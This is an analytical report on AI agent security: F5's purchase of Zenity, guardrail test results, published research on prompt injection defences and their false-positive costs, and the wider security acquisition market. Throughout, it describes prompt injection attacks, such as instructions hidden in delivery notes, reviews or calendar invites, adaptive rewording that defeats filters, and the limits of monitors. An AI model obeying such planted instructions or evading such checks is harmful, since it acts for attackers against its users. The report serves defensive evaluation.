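SecureIQLab also ran a smaller test of F5's web firewall, using about 2,000 attacks and harmless requests. The firewall alone stopped 19% of the attacks on AI, and the firewall with AI Guardrails stopped 97%. Together they stopped 95% of prompt injection attacks, so one in 20 got through, compared with one in 150 in the larger test. The same company tested the same guardrails at about the same time, so the results most likely differ because it used different attacks. A buyer therefore shouldn't assume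 that either rate will hold for other attacks.

Neither of F5's summaries gives a false-positive rate for the guardrails. This omission is serious because a guardrail that blocked every prompt would score 100% on a test containing only attacks. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper by the analyst firm KuppingerCole that uses the larger test as its example, advises buyers to ask for false-positive rates and for tests on agents. It also criticises vendors for rarely backing their claims with reproducible tests.

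SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) describes a planned comparison of AI security products, which the company would fund itself. Eight of the scenarios test for false positives. One checks that a product lets through security training material that discusses prompt injection. Another checks that it doesn't block a contract just for being long. AI Guardrails could fail that one, since they block any prompt too large to inspect.

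SecureIQLab considered F5 and 17 other vendors for this comparison, but not Zenity. The plan excludes standalone firewalls for agents, so the results would be little guide to products like Zenity's. SecureIQLab meant to publish on 20 July 2026, but no results appear to be public.

The plan's scoring system is useful even without results. A product earns 100% for an attack that it blocks and logs, and 25% for one that it only logs. On that scale, Zenity's documented connection to ChatGPT Enterprise, which monitors but doesn't block, could earn at most 25%.

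F5 sets a similar standard for the industry. Its *Evaluating enterprise AI security* says vendors should demonstrate detection with methods from recognised independent testers, and its *Setting the standard* describes the company's work with AWS, Microsoft and the testing firm NSS Labs on a framework for such tests. F5 partly meets this standard, but Zenity has not yet publicly met it.

### Filters that look for malicious text

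Even a well-run test can mislead if it uses a fixed list of attacks, because a real attacker who fails can reword the attack and try again. The speaker in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that good results on fixed tests can give "a false sense of security".

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences with attacks built for each one. Most of the defences had kept attack success near zero in their designers' own tests. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026).

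That was close to a worst case, since the attackers knew exactly how each defence worked and often had human help. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a weaker and more realistic attacker. They gave simulated agents jobs such as paying bills and booking travel, and hid instructions in material the agents would read, such as hotel reviews. The attacker didn't know which defence was running and could see only which attempts had worked. An AI model used those results to revise the hidden instructions a few times.

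The researchers compared these adapted attacks with a standard fixed one. The table shows how often an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did what the attacker wanted.

| Filter | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% to 88%, depending on the type of task | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

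PIGuard is a classifier built to recognise injected instructions. It stopped the fixed attack every time but cut the success rate of the adapted attacks by only about half.

Even with no attack under way, the PIGuard and ProtectAI filters reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model, often by removing harmless text that the agents needed. In the furniture shop, a customer might write "leave the sofa with my neighbour and ring me first" in the delivery notes. If a filter deleted this because it is an instruction from an outsider, the driver would not see it.

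The wording of the user's request made a big difference. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much the user had left open:

- The user states the action and all the details, as in a request to change an address to one that the user types out.
- The user states the action but leaves details to a document, as in "pay the bill in this file".
- The user leaves the action itself to outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list".

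With PIGuard running, the adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of tasks where the user had stated everything and 54.2% of those where the user had left the action open. Open-ended tasks are easier to attack because, if an agent is supposed to do whatever is on a list, an attacker only has to add an item. That item looks like the others, so a filter that searches for text resembling a command has little to detect. People use agents largely to avoid spelling everything out, so filters do worst on some of the most useful tasks.

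Newer models resist these attacks better. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack worked only 0.3% of the time with no defence, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash the adapted attacks got past PIGuard in 4.6% of cases. So the figures for GPT-4o-mini probably overstate the risk to a company that uses a current model. But attackers can use current models too, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, concludes that stronger models also produce more complex attacks. It calls prompt injection "quite far from solved" even though some tests are nearly saturated.

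Unit 42, the research unit of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested guardrails built into commercial AI platforms and found that their effectiveness varied widely. Some prompt injections got through, and several systems blocked harmless requests, especially requests to review code. Palo Alto sells a competing product, so it benefits when buyers distrust the built-in guardrails. Still, the finding about code review is plausible, because code is full of words like "delete" and "execute", which a text classifier would probably sometimes mistake for signs of an attack.

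### Monitors that judge behaviour

Zenity addresses the weakness of filters by watching what the agent does. Of the defences Ma and colleagues tested, DRIFT is the most similar to this approach. It works out from the user's request which tool calls the agent should need, and restricts the agent to those. It also uses an AI model to judge whether any instruction the agent reads conflicts with the request.

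| Model running the agent | Fixed attack, with DRIFT | Adapted attack, with DRIFT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

DRIFT did much better than the filters on GPT-4o-mini, though the adapted attacks still succeeded at least twice as often as the fixed one on all three models. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed on Claude Haiku 4.5 by about a third, from 70.2% to 45.6%. The fixed attack had hardly ever worked on that model even without DRIFT. For a company that runs low-risk agents on a resistant model, DRIFT could easily do more harm than the attacks it is meant to stop.

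Zenity checks for departures from the user's request without making the agent wait. A false alarm therefore takes up an analyst's time rather than interrupting the agent's work, but the check can come too late to stop a bad action. Zenity can also use the agent's past behaviour, which an attacker can't change by planting text in a delivery note, whereas DRIFT can use only the current request.

Ma and colleagues found that attacks adapted to a defence generally worked better when the defence relied on a trained model while the agent was running. Zenity uses an AI model to judge intent, so it might have the same weakness. Nobody outside the company has published a test that would show whether it does.

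A monitor also needs a clear purpose to compare the agent's behaviour with. If an employee tells her agent to "sort out the supplier emails", then paying an invoice, changing a supplier's bank details and forwarding a price list could all fit the request. The agent could ask her what she means, but that may make it more vulnerable to attack. Sehwag and colleagues, cited by Ma and colleagues, found that agents became much easier to hijack while they were trying to clear up an ambiguous request.

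AI systems may also become harder to monitor. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examine this risk in *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report based partly on 25 interviews with experts.

### Designs that limit what an agent can do

Another approach accepts that some malicious text will reach the model and tries to make sure that it can't change much. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In the furniture shop, it would work roughly like this:

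1. A model that sees only the customer's question writes a short program, which looks up the order and emails the delivery date to the customer.
2. A separate model reads the delivery note. It has no tools, and it can only return a piece of information, such as a date.
3. The software that runs the program labels each piece of information with its origin.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks those labels against the shop's policy. The policy might say that an address from a delivery note can never become the recipient of an email.

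The instruction to redirect ten sofas would fail at the second step, because the model that reads it can't call the database and the program contains no step that changes an order. Rewording the note to be more persuasive wouldn't help the attacker.

In the *AutoDojo* tests, CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed. Two related designs, Progent and ROPE, caused smaller drops, of at most 7 percentage points each. Progent restricts which tools an agent can call for a given request. On GPT-4o-mini, the adapted attacks succeeded against it 7.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% with no defence. ROPE lets the agent use a sensitive detail, such as a payee, only if it can trace that detail back to the user.

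Ma and three other *AutoDojo* researchers also designed ROPE, so another team should repeat that result. Progent is the more useful comparison for F5 and Zenity because their products, like Progent, can block particular tools with a fixed rule.

These designs block attacks on open-ended tasks partly by preventing the agent from doing the tasks. When a user asked an agent to carry out whatever a web page said, Progent and DRIFT often allowed it only to read, so neither an attacker nor the user could make it send money. Read-only access is a sensible default for a payment system, but a company that bought an agent to work through its inbox would soon remove the restriction.

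Someone also has to write the policies, and Ma and colleagues describe ROPE and CaMeL as immune to reworded attacks only if those policies are correct. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some features of that language make it hard to prove where information can end up, and recommends a simpler language made for the purpose.

A design like CaMeL can't stop an agent from passing on false information either. If an attacker changes the delivery date in the note, the agent may email the wrong date to the customer, since its task is to report that date.

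*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* argues more broadly that confidence in designs that limit actions was premature, because they hadn't faced the kind of determined, well-informed attack that defeated the earlier defences. The *AutoDojo* results are encouraging but only partly answer this objection, because the attacker in those tests was deliberately weaker.

F5 and Zenity couldn't simply add CaMeL to a customer's agents, because CaMeL replaces the program that runs the agent. For Copilot Studio or Agentforce, that program belongs to Microsoft or Salesforce. F5 and Zenity can enforce simpler limits from outside it, such as blocking an agent from using a refund tool.

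### A thousand false alarms a day

Laboratory tests usually contain many attacks, whereas real agents spend nearly all their time on legitimate work. False positives therefore matter much more in practice than a detector's test accuracy suggests.

Suppose a large company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 20 are hostile. Its detector catches 95% of the hostile actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

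The detector catches 19 hostile actions and misses one. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,980 legitimate actions, or 0.1%. Only 19 of the security team's roughly 1,019 alerts, about one in 54, are real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the team needs about 170 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

A better catch rate would hardly help. Even if the detector caught all 20 hostile actions, the team would still have to find them among 1,020 alerts.

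If the product blocks actions instead of raising alerts, nobody has to read the 1,000 false alarms, but 1,000 legitimate actions fail. Agents make this worse because they take many actions per job. If each job takes 20 actions, the company's agents do 50,000 jobs a day, and wrongly blocked actions would interrupt about 2% of them. An employee who used an agent for ten jobs a day would have a job interrupted about once a week.

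Context about the agents could reduce the false alarms. Suppose 600 of them come from an order agent that emails customers at addresses outside the company, and 300 from a backup agent that copies thousands of files each night. Zenity's records would show that both are doing their normal work. If the company used those records to dismiss the 900 alerts, 119 would remain, and 16% of those would be real.

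Getting much further would be difficult:

| Share of alerts that are real | False alarms a day | False-positive rate | Reduction in false alarms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, without context | 1,000 | 0.1% | None |
| 10% | 171 | 0.017% | 6 times |
| 50% | 19 | 0.0019% | 53 times |
| 90% | 2 | 0.0002% | About 470 times |

For half the alerts to be real, context would have to rule out 981 of the 1,000 false alarms without dismissing any real alerts. The first 900 were easy to rule out because they came from two agents that did the same thing every day. Many of the others would be legitimate but unusual actions, like the first request for last quarter's budget, and a record of past behaviour makes those look more suspicious.

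Context can also hide attacks. If four of the 19 hostile actions the detector caught were emails from the order agent, a rule that dismissed alerts about that agent's emails would dismiss those four too. The team would have fewer alerts to read, but it would miss five attacks a day instead of one.

The example assumes a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which may be too low. The closest published figure for F5 comes from SecureIQLab's smaller test, in which F5 says its web firewall achieved 93.4% "false positive avoidance". This presumably means that the firewall wrongly blocked 6.6% of the harmless requests. At that rate, a million actions would produce 66,000 false alarms. Testers often choose harmless requests that resemble attacks, though, so the firewall should do better on ordinary traffic. AI Guardrails are a separate product and may have a quite different rate.

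The estimate of twenty hostile actions a day may also be too high. SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* notes that OWASP ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language models in August 2026 despite a relatively low number of recorded incidents. Companies surely fail to record some, but if only two actions in a million were hostile, about one alert in 500 would be real, and analysts used to dismissing false alerts might well dismiss the real one too.

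### Do several imperfect layers add up?

Security companies generally accept that each of these defences sometimes fails, and argue that customers should use several. Zenity's *The Future of AI Security is in Securing Agent Actions, Not Prompts*, a page promoting a Gartner report, says that filtering prompts can't secure agents without controls on what they do. Recommending several defences helps these companies sell more products, but the Google DeepMind team also recommends it, as do many researchers with nothing to sell.

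The false-positive example shows why the argument is attractive. Suppose the company adds a second, equally accurate detector, and the two make mistakes independently.

| When the company acts | Hostile actions caught, out of 20 | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| One detector flags the action | 19 | 1,000 |
| Either of two detectors flags it | Nearly 20 | 2,000 |
| Both detectors flag it | 18 | 1 |

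Requiring both detectors to agree misses one more attack a day but removes almost every false alarm. This is probably the best argument for combining F5 and Zenity, since F5 would judge the text and traffic while Zenity judged the agent's behaviour.

The two products' false alarms may not be independent. An agent that sends a spreadsheet to a new supplier, for example, might trigger both for the same innocent reason. If one in 20 of F5's false alarms also set off Zenity's, the company would get 50 false alarms a day instead of one. About a quarter of its alerts would then be real, which is still far better than 2%, so the vendors' argument about false alarms holds even under this fairly harsh assumption.

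Layering defences works less well at reducing missed attacks, because an attacker looks for text that gets past every layer at once. An instruction that reads like ordinary business data can fool a filter, and if the agent's job is to act on such data, the result may also look normal to a monitor. Because the two products can both miss the same attack, it is unsafe to multiply two 5% miss rates and promise that only one attack in 400 will get through.

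Attackers can also keep trying. If F5's guardrails miss 0.67% of prompt injections, as in the larger SecureIQLab test, someone who sent 100 differently worded calendar invites would have about an even chance of getting at least one through, assuming each had the same chance. Another layer can help here because the failed attempts would leave a trail, and a security team that noticed it could block the sender. But the team would have to spot that trail among the day's false alarms, and a careful attacker would first test the invites on a copy of the filter. Anyone can download some of the filters that Ma and colleagues tested.

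Layered defences help most when at least one layer doesn't have to recognise the attack. A read-only database account for the shop's order agent would stop the sofa theft without limiting the agent's useful work, whether or not F5 or Zenity detected the attack in the delivery note. The refund agent is harder to protect because its job is to pay refunds. The shop could require a person to approve any refund that the agent started after reading a customer's text, but customers usually ask for refunds in writing, so an employee would end up approving nearly all of them.

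## Why are security companies buying AI protection firms?

Larger security companies have been buying the makers of such defences since at least 2024, even though the defences miss some attacks. The table shows the 2025 and 2026 purchases most like F5's. Most of the 2025 prices come from *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, a market review by the research firm Forrester, and most of the 2025 dates come from Security Careers Help, a less authoritative website.

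| Announced | Buyer | Target | Price | What the target does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million or $700 million | Secures AI models and applications |
| May 2025 | Tenable | Apex Security | About $105 million | Finds risks in a company's use of AI |
| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million | Monitors employees' use of generative AI |
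| September 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300 million to $350 million | Governs how a company uses AI |
| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Checks prompts and responses |
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | About $300 million | Puts guardrails on models and agents |
| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | About $260 million, reported | Monitors employees' use of AI tools |
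| June 2026 | F5 | SurePath AI | Undisclosed | Finds AI use in network traffic |
| July 2026 | Cyera | Oasis Security | About $1 billion, reported | Controls the accounts that programs and agents use |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | Undisclosed, reportedly $400 million | Traces and checks agents' decisions |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | Undisclosed, reportedly $95 million | Attacks AI systems to find weaknesses |
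| December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | About $700 million | Monitors and restrains agents |

The higher figure for Protect AI comes from Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025*. The law firm knew the terms because it advised Palo Alto Networks on the purchase, but its figure may include something that Forrester left out.

F5 is paying nearly four times as much for Zenity as it did for CalypsoAI, and only Oasis clearly cost more. Dina (2026), in *Cyera buys Oasis Security for $1bn to police AI agents*, called Cyera's purchase of Oasis the biggest deal yet in agent security. About $700 million of that price is cash and the rest is stock. F5's announced price excludes the stock for Zenity's staff, so the two deals may be closer in size than they look. The prices alone don't show whether F5 is overpaying, because that depends on each target's revenue.

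Two much larger agreements from November 2026 are signs of wider consolidation, but they don't help in judging Zenity's price. CrowdStrike, which protects laptops and servers, agreed to pay $43.9 billion in stock for the network security company Zscaler. *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion* (Otto, 2026) describes the deal as part of CrowdStrike's effort to play a larger role in securing agents, but Zscaler is an established company with a large business of its own. Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay $4.5 billion in stock for Applied Compute, which would take Palo Alto into training AI models. Its chief executive, Nikesh Arora, said this "will dwarf" the security business if it works, according to *Palo Alto Networks buys AI startup Applied Compute for $4.5bn in stock* (Dina, 2026).

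Security companies were already buying each other rapidly. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) counted more than 420 acquisitions in 2025, about 35 a month, and 42 in February 2026. Kovacs (2026) counted 37 in October. Two months are a small sample, but they suggest that AI has changed what these companies buy more than how often they buy.

### Do customers want fewer suppliers?

Acquiring companies often say that customers want one company to handle all of their AI security. Zscaler's chief executive, Jay Chaudhry, said "customers looking for a comprehensive AI security solution" drove its decision to join CrowdStrike (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On CrowdStrike’s ‘Watershed’ Zscaler Acquisition Deal*).

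This is believable because if the furniture shop bought security for its laptops, network and agents from three different suppliers, somebody would have to piece together an attack from three sets of records. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, gave the example of an agent that takes sensitive data from a laptop and sends it to an unapproved model. CrowdStrike would detect the activity on the laptop, and Zscaler would track where the data went. Kurtz promised "one kill switch" that would stop the agent on the device and cut its connection.

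But more than 2,000 customers already use both CrowdStrike and Zscaler, and were willing to deal with two suppliers to get the products they wanted. Mark Grassmann of Alchemy Technology Group, which sells CrowdStrike's products, had earlier told Alspach's publication, CRN, that his firm favoured combining the best products from several vendors. Security companies also have their own reason to prefer consolidation, because a customer who buys everything from one company spends more there and finds it harder to leave.

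Customers can have fewer suppliers without having fewer products. Zscaler bought SPLX, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, in November 2025. Dreadnode does much the same, so CrowdStrike would end up with two testing tools and have to merge them or drop one. F5 has similar work to do with its own purchases.

### Is buying faster than building?

Buying Zenity would give F5 some large customers, a team of experienced threat researchers and a product that already works with several agent platforms. F5 would also avoid the risk of spending three years on a product that didn't work. It isn't buying Zenity to save on salaries, because $700 million could pay a team the size of Zenity's 260-person staff for about nine years, assuming each employee cost $300,000 a year.

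The newsletter writer kenhuangus argues in *Agentic AI Security* that buyers want research talent and instant integration as well as technology. The acquired firms do have research talent, but "instant" overstates the speed of integration. F5 took about nine months after buying CalypsoAI to launch a platform that used its technology, which is still much less than the five years Zenity has existed.

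Some security companies make more than one such purchase. F5 and CrowdStrike each bought an AI protection firm in September 2025, and both were buying again within 15 months. Deutscher reports that F5 says Zenity will let it handle several uses that its current technology doesn't cover.

CrowdStrike also builds some controls itself. Its AI Kill Switch lets an administrator shut down an agent, cut off its network access and prevent it from restarting (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). CrowdStrike already had software on its customers' devices, which probably made the switch much easier to build than a product that judges an agent's decisions. But a person has to activate it, and in the calendar attack, the agent could have sent out the passwords before anyone noticed.

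Buyers are less likely to mention their fear that rivals will buy the best start-ups first. Cato Networks, F5, Check Point and CrowdStrike all announced purchases between 3 and 16 September 2025. If there are only a few good start-ups, a company that spends a year deciding whether to build its own product may find that competitors have bought them all.

Waiting can also raise the price. In *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), KuppingerCole analyst Jonathan Care said that investors were putting more money into fewer companies and favouring AI because they expected to sell those companies profitably. Each large acquisition supports that expectation. After investors valued Zenity at $500 million in August, its owners had little reason to accept less from F5.

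### Are agents spreading faster than controls?

According to Techzine, F5 found that 98% of organisations are preparing for AI agents and that adoption is outpacing the controls meant to manage them. "Preparing" could mean anything from running thousands of agents to only discussing them. Cyera says that non-human identities, the accounts that software uses to log in, grew by nearly 500% in six months at large companies. But backup programs and scripts also use such accounts, so the figure doesn't show how fast agents are spreading.

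Both companies sell the controls they say are missing, so customer spending is better evidence. Palo Alto Networks said demand for AI security had helped it beat expectations for the quarter it reported in November, according to *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth* (Alspach, 2026). Zenity's sales are growing too, but the $20 million F5 expects from them this fiscal year would be only around half a percent of F5's revenue, so F5 is buying mostly for demand it expects later.

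Agents are probably spreading faster than the controls on them, since an employee can build one in an afternoon and a security review can take weeks. But customers won't necessarily respond by buying a product like Zenity's. They could also give agents narrower permissions, as the furniture shop could with a read-only database account, or use whatever controls come with the platform.

### Will platform owners build the controls in?

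Care expects many AI security products, including model scanning and most posture management, to become features of larger products. He says standalone detection of prompt injection is "on borrowed time" because gateways and AI developers will absorb it. He expects a lasting market for products that determine what an agent may do, and on whose behalf, while it is running.

Care compares this with fraud detection, a market he helped define at Gartner. Fraud vendors first sold separate tools, such as one that recognised a customer's device and another that applied fixed rules. The tools became a market when buyers wanted to combine their signals and decide on each payment as it happened. The comparison is helpful, but fraud is easier to learn from because customers dispute payments they didn't make, so a bank finds out about many of its mistakes within weeks. If an agent sends a file to the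 wrong supplier, perhaps nobody will ever report it.

Care has no apparent stake in F5's deal, although analyst firms often sell their services to vendors as well as buyers. If he is right, Zenity's posture management will be hard to sell separately for long, while its ability to block actions will keep its value. But blocking is also the part of Zenity's product that depends most on other companies' permission. Care expects products like CalypsoAI's prompt filter to become part of gateways, but F5 has a gateway that can include it.

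Microsoft is already building controls for AI agents into its own products. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) announced features for containing agent risk in Microsoft 365 E7, a subscription bundle for large companies. Two weeks later, *Microsoft named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™* (Abdo and Smith, 2026) reported that Gartner had ranked Microsoft's Agent 365 among the leading platforms for managing agents. A platform owner can inspect every step an agent takes on its platform without asking anyone for access, and a customer who already pays for the bundle may see no reason to buy another product.

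Microsoft is weakest on other companies' platforms, such as the one that runs the furniture shop's refund agent. It markets Agent 365 for agents built elsewhere too, but Salesforce has little reason to let a competitor block its agents. Microsoft also earns money from the agents it would restrain. Strict default settings would make the agents safer, but customers might find them less useful.

The history of antivirus software suggests that built-in protection doesn't eliminate independent suppliers. Microsoft has included antivirus in Windows for years, and CrowdStrike still became large enough to offer $43.9 billion in stock for Zscaler. But independents had to offer businesses something clearly better than the free version, and many home users stopped paying for antivirus.

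AI laboratories are buying security companies too. OpenAI announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo, which tests agents for weaknesses, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Coker, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought a cybersecurity start-up in October. These purchases could simply help each laboratory make its own models safer, so they don't show that either plans to police its rivals' agents.

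Better models would still hurt some security products. If a model almost always ignored the instruction in a delivery note, the furniture shop would have less reason to pay F5 to filter the note. But the shop would have to give even an excellent model its rule against automatic refunds above $500, and would still want a separate check in case the model broke the rule. AI laboratories are therefore a bigger threat to F5's AI Guardrails than to Zenity.

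Alspach (2026) reports in *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* that the New York reseller Presidio is trying harder to tell AI security start-ups with long-term value from those with narrow features. The larger companies' plans suggest that many of the start-ups they are buying have narrow features. For example, Fiddler will become a part of CrowdStrike's Falcon platform called Falcon Observe, according to Otto (2026) in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*.

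A feature can still be worth $400 million if it helps sell the rest of a platform. F5 could partly justify Zenity's price by keeping customers who would otherwise move to a competitor. That benefit would be hard for outsiders to measure, because F5's accounts wouldn't show which sales of older products it would have lost without Zenity.

### Where F5 stands

F5's competitors control other places where a company can stop an agent:

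| Place | Who is strong there | What a control there can stop | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | CrowdStrike, SentinelOne | A coding agent deleting files on a laptop | Agents that run entirely in a cloud service |
| Identity system | Microsoft; Cyera, with Oasis | An agent logging in or using access it shouldn't have | Misuse of access that the agent needs |
| Agent platform or cloud | Microsoft, Salesforce, Amazon | Any step that an agent takes on the platform | Agents on other platforms |
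| Traffic leaving the company | Zscaler | An employee's agent sending data to an unapproved model | Traffic between two outside services |
| Traffic to the company's own applications | F5 | A refund request from any agent | Work that never reaches those applications |

F5's position is most useful to companies that run important applications themselves. A bank that already sends its customers' requests through BIG-IP can check agents' requests there too, without adding another device. CrowdStrike's software on the bank's laptops wouldn't help if the request came from an agent in Salesforce's cloud. F5 also doesn't sell a leading AI model or a popular agent platform, so it has less reason than Microsoft to favour one company's agents over another's.

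Other companies can inspect traffic too. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing and Governing AI Agents At Scale Through A Unified AI Gateway* describes a plan to combine the company's AI security product with a gateway from Portkey, which sits between a customer's agents and the models they use. F5's proxies can also do this, but a company setting up its first agents has no particular reason to choose F5. F5's advantage is greatest where its equipment is already installed, in front of older applications.

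CrowdStrike will also compete directly with AI Guardrails. Fiddler's filters block malicious prompts and harmful output, and Fiddler says they add less than 80 milliseconds to each request they review. A job that calls a model 20 times would need 40 checks to cover every prompt and response, which would add about three seconds at most. F5 would need to match that speed for agents that serve waiting customers.

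F5's main competitor would be CrowdStrike and Zscaler combined, which would start with more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue, roughly three times F5's total revenue. They expect to complete their deal between August 2027 and January 2028, at least four months after F5 plans to own Zenity. That head start is small because F5 may need until late 2027 to build a combined product, while CrowdStrike and Zscaler have been connecting their products for years. CrowdStrike also expects to own Fiddler and Dreadnode by the end of January 2027, possibly before F5's engineers can start work on Zenity.

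## What could change for customers of F5 and Zenity?

F5's engineers can't start that work until F5 owns Zenity, which F5 expects to happen early in 2027. Customers of either company should notice little change before then. Competition law in the US and many other countries forbids a buyer from taking control of a company before regulators clear the purchase, so F5 can't yet set Zenity's prices or decide what Zenity builds.

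Zenity's customer contracts should stay in force after the deal closes. F5 is buying Zenity's shares, so the company that signed each contract would still exist and would have to honour the agreed price and terms until the contract ran out. Some contracts have a change-of-control clause, which lets the customer leave if the supplier gets a new owner.

KBY Technologies argues that vendors are most willing to make commitments while a deal is in progress. That may be true of F5's sales staff, but Zenity probably has less freedom than usual. Purchase agreements often require the seller to get the buyer's consent before signing unusual contracts. Zenity could easily renew a contract for a year on its normal terms, but might not be able to promise a five-year price freeze.

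### Standalone or fully integrated?

F5 appears to have described Zenity's future in two ways. According to KBY Technologies, GovInfoSecurity reported that F5 would still offer Zenity as a standalone cloud service and that customers would keep their flexibility in how they buy it. But Faisal reports that F5 said the two companies will fully integrate into a single AI security platform. *700-Millionen-Deal bei KI-Sicherheit* (2026), a German news report, has almost the same sentence, so both reports probably took it from F5's announcement.

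Both statements can be true if "integrate" refers to how F5 builds the software and "standalone" to how F5 sells it. The furniture shop could subscribe to Zenity alone, and a bank could get the same software connected to its BIG-IP devices.

The standalone promise is the weaker of the two because KBY Technologies couldn't find it in F5's press release. As reported, it also has no end date and doesn't specify which features the standalone version would get. F5 could keep the promise for years while putting every important new feature into the larger platform.

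F5 has kept NGINX as a separate product under the NGINX name in the seven years since buying it, but was selling CalypsoAI's technology under the F5 name within about four months. Zenity looks more like CalypsoAI, since F5 wants both for the same platform. NGINX also had a huge number of users who could have taken its open-source code and continued without F5, an option Zenity's customers don't have.

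Customers who want the combined product may have to wait. KBY Technologies expects separate consoles and licences until F5 can show one policy that covers models, users and agents. It advises against signing a multi-year contract based on a roadmap slide.

Customers may also pay more. F5 expects Zenity to add at least one percentage point to its revenue growth in both fiscal 2028 and 2029. If F5's fiscal 2027 revenue is $3.4 billion to $3.8 billion, one point is worth $34 million to $38 million. Zenity would then have to bring in at least $54 million in fiscal 2028, compared with the $27 million to $40 million a year implied by F5's 2027 forecast.

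Most of the increase could come from new customers, but F5 could also reach part of its target by charging Zenity's existing customers more at renewal. If Zenity has just over 50 customers now, the average one already pays between $500,000 and $800,000 a year.

### Will Zenity still work with Microsoft's agents?

The analyst firm Futurum sees a tension in the deal, according to KBY Technologies, because Zenity connects to Microsoft's Copilot Studio and feeds into Microsoft's scoring of agent risk, but would now belong to a company that competes with Microsoft in security. Futurum says it is unclear how Microsoft will respond. KBY Technologies had seen no comment from Microsoft three days after the announcement.

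Zenity's connection to Copilot Studio is well established, because both Microsoft and Zenity document it. The evidence that Zenity's findings affect Microsoft's risk scores is weaker, because it comes secondhand from Futurum and F5's release doesn't name any specific Microsoft product. If Futurum is right, an agent that Zenity caught reading payroll files might get a higher risk score in Microsoft's own tools, and Microsoft would lose that information if it cut Zenity off.

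The sale would also end a financial tie, because Microsoft's venture arm is one of Zenity's investors.

I doubt that Microsoft would block Zenity outright. Some of Zenity's large, regulated customers may be willing to use Copilot Studio only with an outside check on it. Those customers are probably worth far more to Microsoft than the security sales it would win by blocking Zenity. Microsoft has also let CrowdStrike and other competitors protect Windows for years.

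Microsoft is more likely to reduce the need for Zenity. It now gives every new Copilot Studio agent an Entra Agent ID, according to KBY Technologies. Entra is Microsoft's system for managing logins, and an Agent ID is an agent's own entry there, much like an employee's account. An administrator can see that the agent exists, limit what it can log in to and disable it. If the furniture shop's order agent used its own identity, the database's records could show the agent instead of the employee who built it.

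An agent's identity doesn't show whether a permitted action is sensible, so checking it wouldn't have stopped the calendar attack. Microsoft's Guardian Agents are closer to what Zenity sells. *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Guardian Agents monitor other AI agents, detect risky behaviour and restrict an agent's access when it strays from its job.

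Entra Agent ID could also help F5, which needs to match the traffic it handles to the agents in Zenity's records. If an agent sent its Entra identity with every request, F5's proxy could look up that identity. This would solve the problem for many of Microsoft's agents, but it would make F5 dependent on one more Microsoft feature.

Customers should prepare for the connection to fail, whatever the cause. Copilot Studio doesn't wait long for Zenity's answer, so if the connection broke, every agent might keep running and the security team might not notice for weeks. The furniture shop could guard against this by having a test agent attempt something forbidden every morning and checking that Zenity blocks it.

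### Can customers trust F5 with their agents' traffic?

In October 2025, F5 disclosed that hackers backed by a foreign government had gained long-term access to some of its systems, including the one its engineers use to develop BIG-IP. The hackers stole part of BIG-IP's source code and information about vulnerabilities F5 had not yet made public. Some of the stolen files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their F5 products. F5 had discovered the intrusion in August, and the US Justice Department allowed it to delay the announcement.

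F5 said it knew of no critical vulnerability among those in the stolen files. It found no sign that the hackers had changed its source code or the process that turns it into finished products, and two outside security firms, NCC Group and IOActive, agreed. It also found no evidence that the hackers had reached NGINX's code or the Distributed Cloud service. F5 replaced credentials, tightened access to its systems and released many fixes on the day of the announcement. It also offered customers free monitoring software for BIG-IP from CrowdStrike, now one of its main competitors in agent security. The US government ordered federal agencies to install the fixes, some of them within a week.

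F5 responded reasonably, but it can't get the code back. Anyone who has the code can search it for new flaws as long as F5 keeps using it, so customers may have less time to install each update before an attack.

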